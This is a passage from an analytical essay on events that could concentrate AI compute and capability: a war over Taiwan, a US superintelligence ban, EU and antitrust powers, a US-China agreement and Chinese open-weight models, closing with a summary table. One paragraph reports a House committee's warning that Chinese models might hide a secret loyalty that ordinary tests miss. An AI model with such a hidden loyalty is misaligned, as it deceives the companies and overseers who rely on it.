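Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that AI uses, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026), which modelled several five-year scenarios for the island. In the worst, China invades, the United States joins the fighting, and the world economy loses about $10.6 trillion in the first year. The table shows the estimated loss for each economy.

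| Economy | Loss of output in the first year of a US-China war |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% |
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| World | 9.6% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |

The Taiwanese figure is an assumption based on other modern wars. The American loss could exceed 6.6%, because the estimate omits Chinese export bans on critical minerals and may understate a crash in AI investment. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a blockade without a war would cut output of advanced electronics such as smartphones by 60%, compared with a 75% cut outside China in a war.

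Such a war would tend to slow the growth of the leading developers' shares of compute. Patel expects the world to add 50 GW of AI compute in 2027. If a war at the start of that year cut this by 62%, the world would add only 19 GW, for a total of 79 GW instead of 110. OpenAI and Anthropic would together have 26% at the end of the year instead of 32%, even if they still took 45% of the new chips. The cut could well be deeper, because the leading AI chips depend on Taiwan more than advanced chips in general.

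If developers could no longer buy new chips, the chips already in data centres would become much more valuable. A developer could add computing power only by taking over someone else's chips, so owners such as Google would gain power over tenants such as OpenAI when leases expired.

How long this lasted would depend on how quickly factories elsewhere could replace Taiwan's. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that TSMC's competitors would need 20 months to catch up. It also cites a much more pessimistic estimate, in which world processor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

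The post leaves open whether the United States or China would come out ahead. The United States would lose its main chip supplier but keep TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. China would keep its own factories, but it also relies on Taiwanese chips, and Washington would probably crack down on chip smuggling. A negotiated settlement could help China more than a war, if the United States agreed to loosen its export controls or let China use TSMC's technology.

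The later a war came, the more it might favour China. In Patel's fastest case, China adds 50 GW in 2029, equivalent to about 20 GW of American chips, and everyone else adds roughly 45 GW. Suppose a war cut everyone else's additions by 62%, to 17 GW, and China's by 30%, the shortfall Bloomberg Economics expects for Chinese industry. China would then add the equivalent of 14 GW, nearly as much as the rest of the world. This is probably close to the best case for China, because new factories in Arizona and elsewhere should reduce the rest of the world's losses by 2029. The United States would also still have far more installed chips than China.

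War could also combine several American AI companies into one. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* adapts the AI 2027 scenario into a simple model in which the leading American company merges with others right after an invasion of Taiwan, multiplying its compute by 2.5. At the end of 2025, that would have raised OpenAI's share of the world's compute from 11% to 27%. In the model, the American lead survives the invasion but shrinks to three months if China also steals the leading company's AI. The merger is an assumption, but it is consistent with the Council on Foreign Relations survey, in which 53% of respondents expected a conflict between the United States and China to concentrate frontier AI.

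Estimates of the chance of a war over Taiwan differ widely. Bloomberg Economics considers it low but rising. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites odds of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. These imply a yearly chance of about 10% in 2028 and 2029. At that rate, the chance between December 2026 and the end of 2032 would be 47%, which seems too high. The post's author thought 22% was a little high and bet against it. A blockade might be more likely than an invasion, but these markets probably don't count blockades.

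### An American ban or pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would affect full research automation most directly. Its broad definition of superintelligence covers AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks and AI that could disempower humanity or overthrow the American government. The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and reviews in place.

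An AI that could only do AI research might fall outside the permanent ban, because AI research is a single field, but the pause would probably cover it. American developers would stop at about the same time, so none could pull ahead. Chinese developers, who are about three to seven months behind, could catch up if the pause lasted longer than that. Sanders and Casar want to prevent this through international agreements and export controls.

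After the pause, developers would need federal approval to release advanced systems. Large companies could afford the reviews more easily than small ones, so the number of frontier developers might fall even though each had less freedom. The agency could veto AI systems but would have no general power to use them, so the bill would do little to help the government itself gain dangerous control. The penalties include a "corporate death penalty". If it were imposed on OpenAI or Anthropic, an unintended effect would be that the other lost its closest competitor.

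In September, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had also resisted calls for more oversight. An AI disaster could quickly change the bill's chances.

### European rules and antitrust law

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the European Union, and fine the developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of annualised revenue is $1.5 billion, about 12 days of its expected 2026 cash burn, so a fine alone would barely slow a leading developer.

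Restricting sales would do more. If the Commission kept one American developer's models off the market, European customers would turn to its competitors, and the other leading developer might gain the most. If it restricted both, Google and open models would gain. Neither measure would stop a company from using its best AI internally, where research automation would happen.

Antitrust law is the most direct obstacle to a merger of the two leaders. American courts can block a merger that may substantially lessen competition. But a buyer can argue that the target would otherwise fail and has no other reasonable buyer, and that defence is strongest in the kind of bust Wheeler fears. Courts have also been reluctant to break up large technology companies. In September 2025 the judge in the American government's case over Google's search monopoly refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser,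 though he barred exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app. Such rulings may help competitors reach customers, but they leave Google's chips and research under one owner.

### An agreement between the United States and China

Equal limits on both countries' AI would keep any one developer from pulling far ahead and would delay full automation. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, its own version of these limits, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

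Such an agreement could also remove the main obstacle to the American government holding a majority of the world's compute. American companies own most of it, but the government cannot direct their chips. To carry out the agreement, officials would have to find nearly all the chips and move them to data centres they could inspect. If the agreement later broke down, the government would know where the chips were and could seize them much more easily. Chinese inspectors would probably notice a seizure but might be unable to stop it.

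A treaty's effect on the concentration of power depends on who controls the chips once the treaty is in force. An agreement that only capped training runs would leave the chips with their current owners and create less risk of concentration, but it would be harder to verify.

### Chinese open-weight models

Cheap open models could reduce the revenue that lets OpenAI and Anthropic outbid others for compute. Patel expects the two companies to earn roughly $75 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, and thinks they would have to pay at most $50 million per megawatt for compute in 2028. If open models cut that revenue by a third, compute at the $50 million price would use up the rest, leaving nothing for salaries and other costs.

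American companies already use Chinese models for routine work. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of an investigation into three such companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI.

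Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so these developers' revenue may understate how much business they are taking from American competitors. The amount is unclear, because a company that uses a free model for simple questions may still buy a better one for difficult work. Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly despite this competition.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that China is deliberately making users dependent on its AI models. State funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But an open model gives its developer less control over dependent customers than a closed one does, because they can keep running a model they have downloaded. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model would take six months, but said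 it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

Hidden behaviour is a more serious route to control. The committee warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. If a model had a secret loyalty to its developer or to the Chinese government, wide adoption would spread that loyalty through American companies. In its published findings, the committee describes this as a risk and does not claim to have found such a loyalty.

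*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want companies to list the models inside their products, and they propose a national effort to build American open models. A ban alone would send some customers back to the closed American developers and raise those developers' income, while good American open models would keep the competition going without relying on China. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper Global Times, object that restrictions would raise American companies' costs. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but the House investigation also found that low cost was one of the main reasons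 companies chose these models.

Open models could matter even more after a bust. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests they could be this boom's equivalent of the assets that earlier booms left behind, because others could keep building on them after their developers failed. Running them would still require chips, though, and the surviving companies might own most of those.

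### Thresholds affected and direction

| Event | Thresholds affected | Direction | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment downturn | Compute majority, research automation | Delays both; may later help surviving owners gain share | Credit tightened in autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic merge, or one fails | Compute majority, capability lead | Towards one company, especially from 2028 | OpenAI has cash for almost three years at its 2026 rate |
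| War or blockade over Taiwan | Compute majority, research automation, capability lead | Freezes compute shares and delays automation; may lead a government to merge developers | Low for now, according to Bloomberg Economics; 37% for an invasion before 2030 on Manifold |
| American ban or pause | Research automation, capability lead | Delays automation and narrows leads; may reduce the number of developers | Long odds in September 2026 |
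| European limits on one developer's sales | Compute majority, through revenue | Away from that company and towards its rivals | The powers are already in force |
| Antitrust action | Compute majority | Away from one company, if courts block mergers | Weakest when a company is failing |
| Agreement between the United States and China | Research automation, capability lead, compute majority | Delays automation and narrows leads; may give governments more control of chips | 5–20% for something like Plan A |
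| Wide use of Chinese open models | Compute majority, capability lead, share of world output | Away from the leading American developers | Already under way |
| Ban on Chinese models without an American substitute | Compute majority, through revenue | Towards the leading American developers | Chairmen have proposed partial limits |
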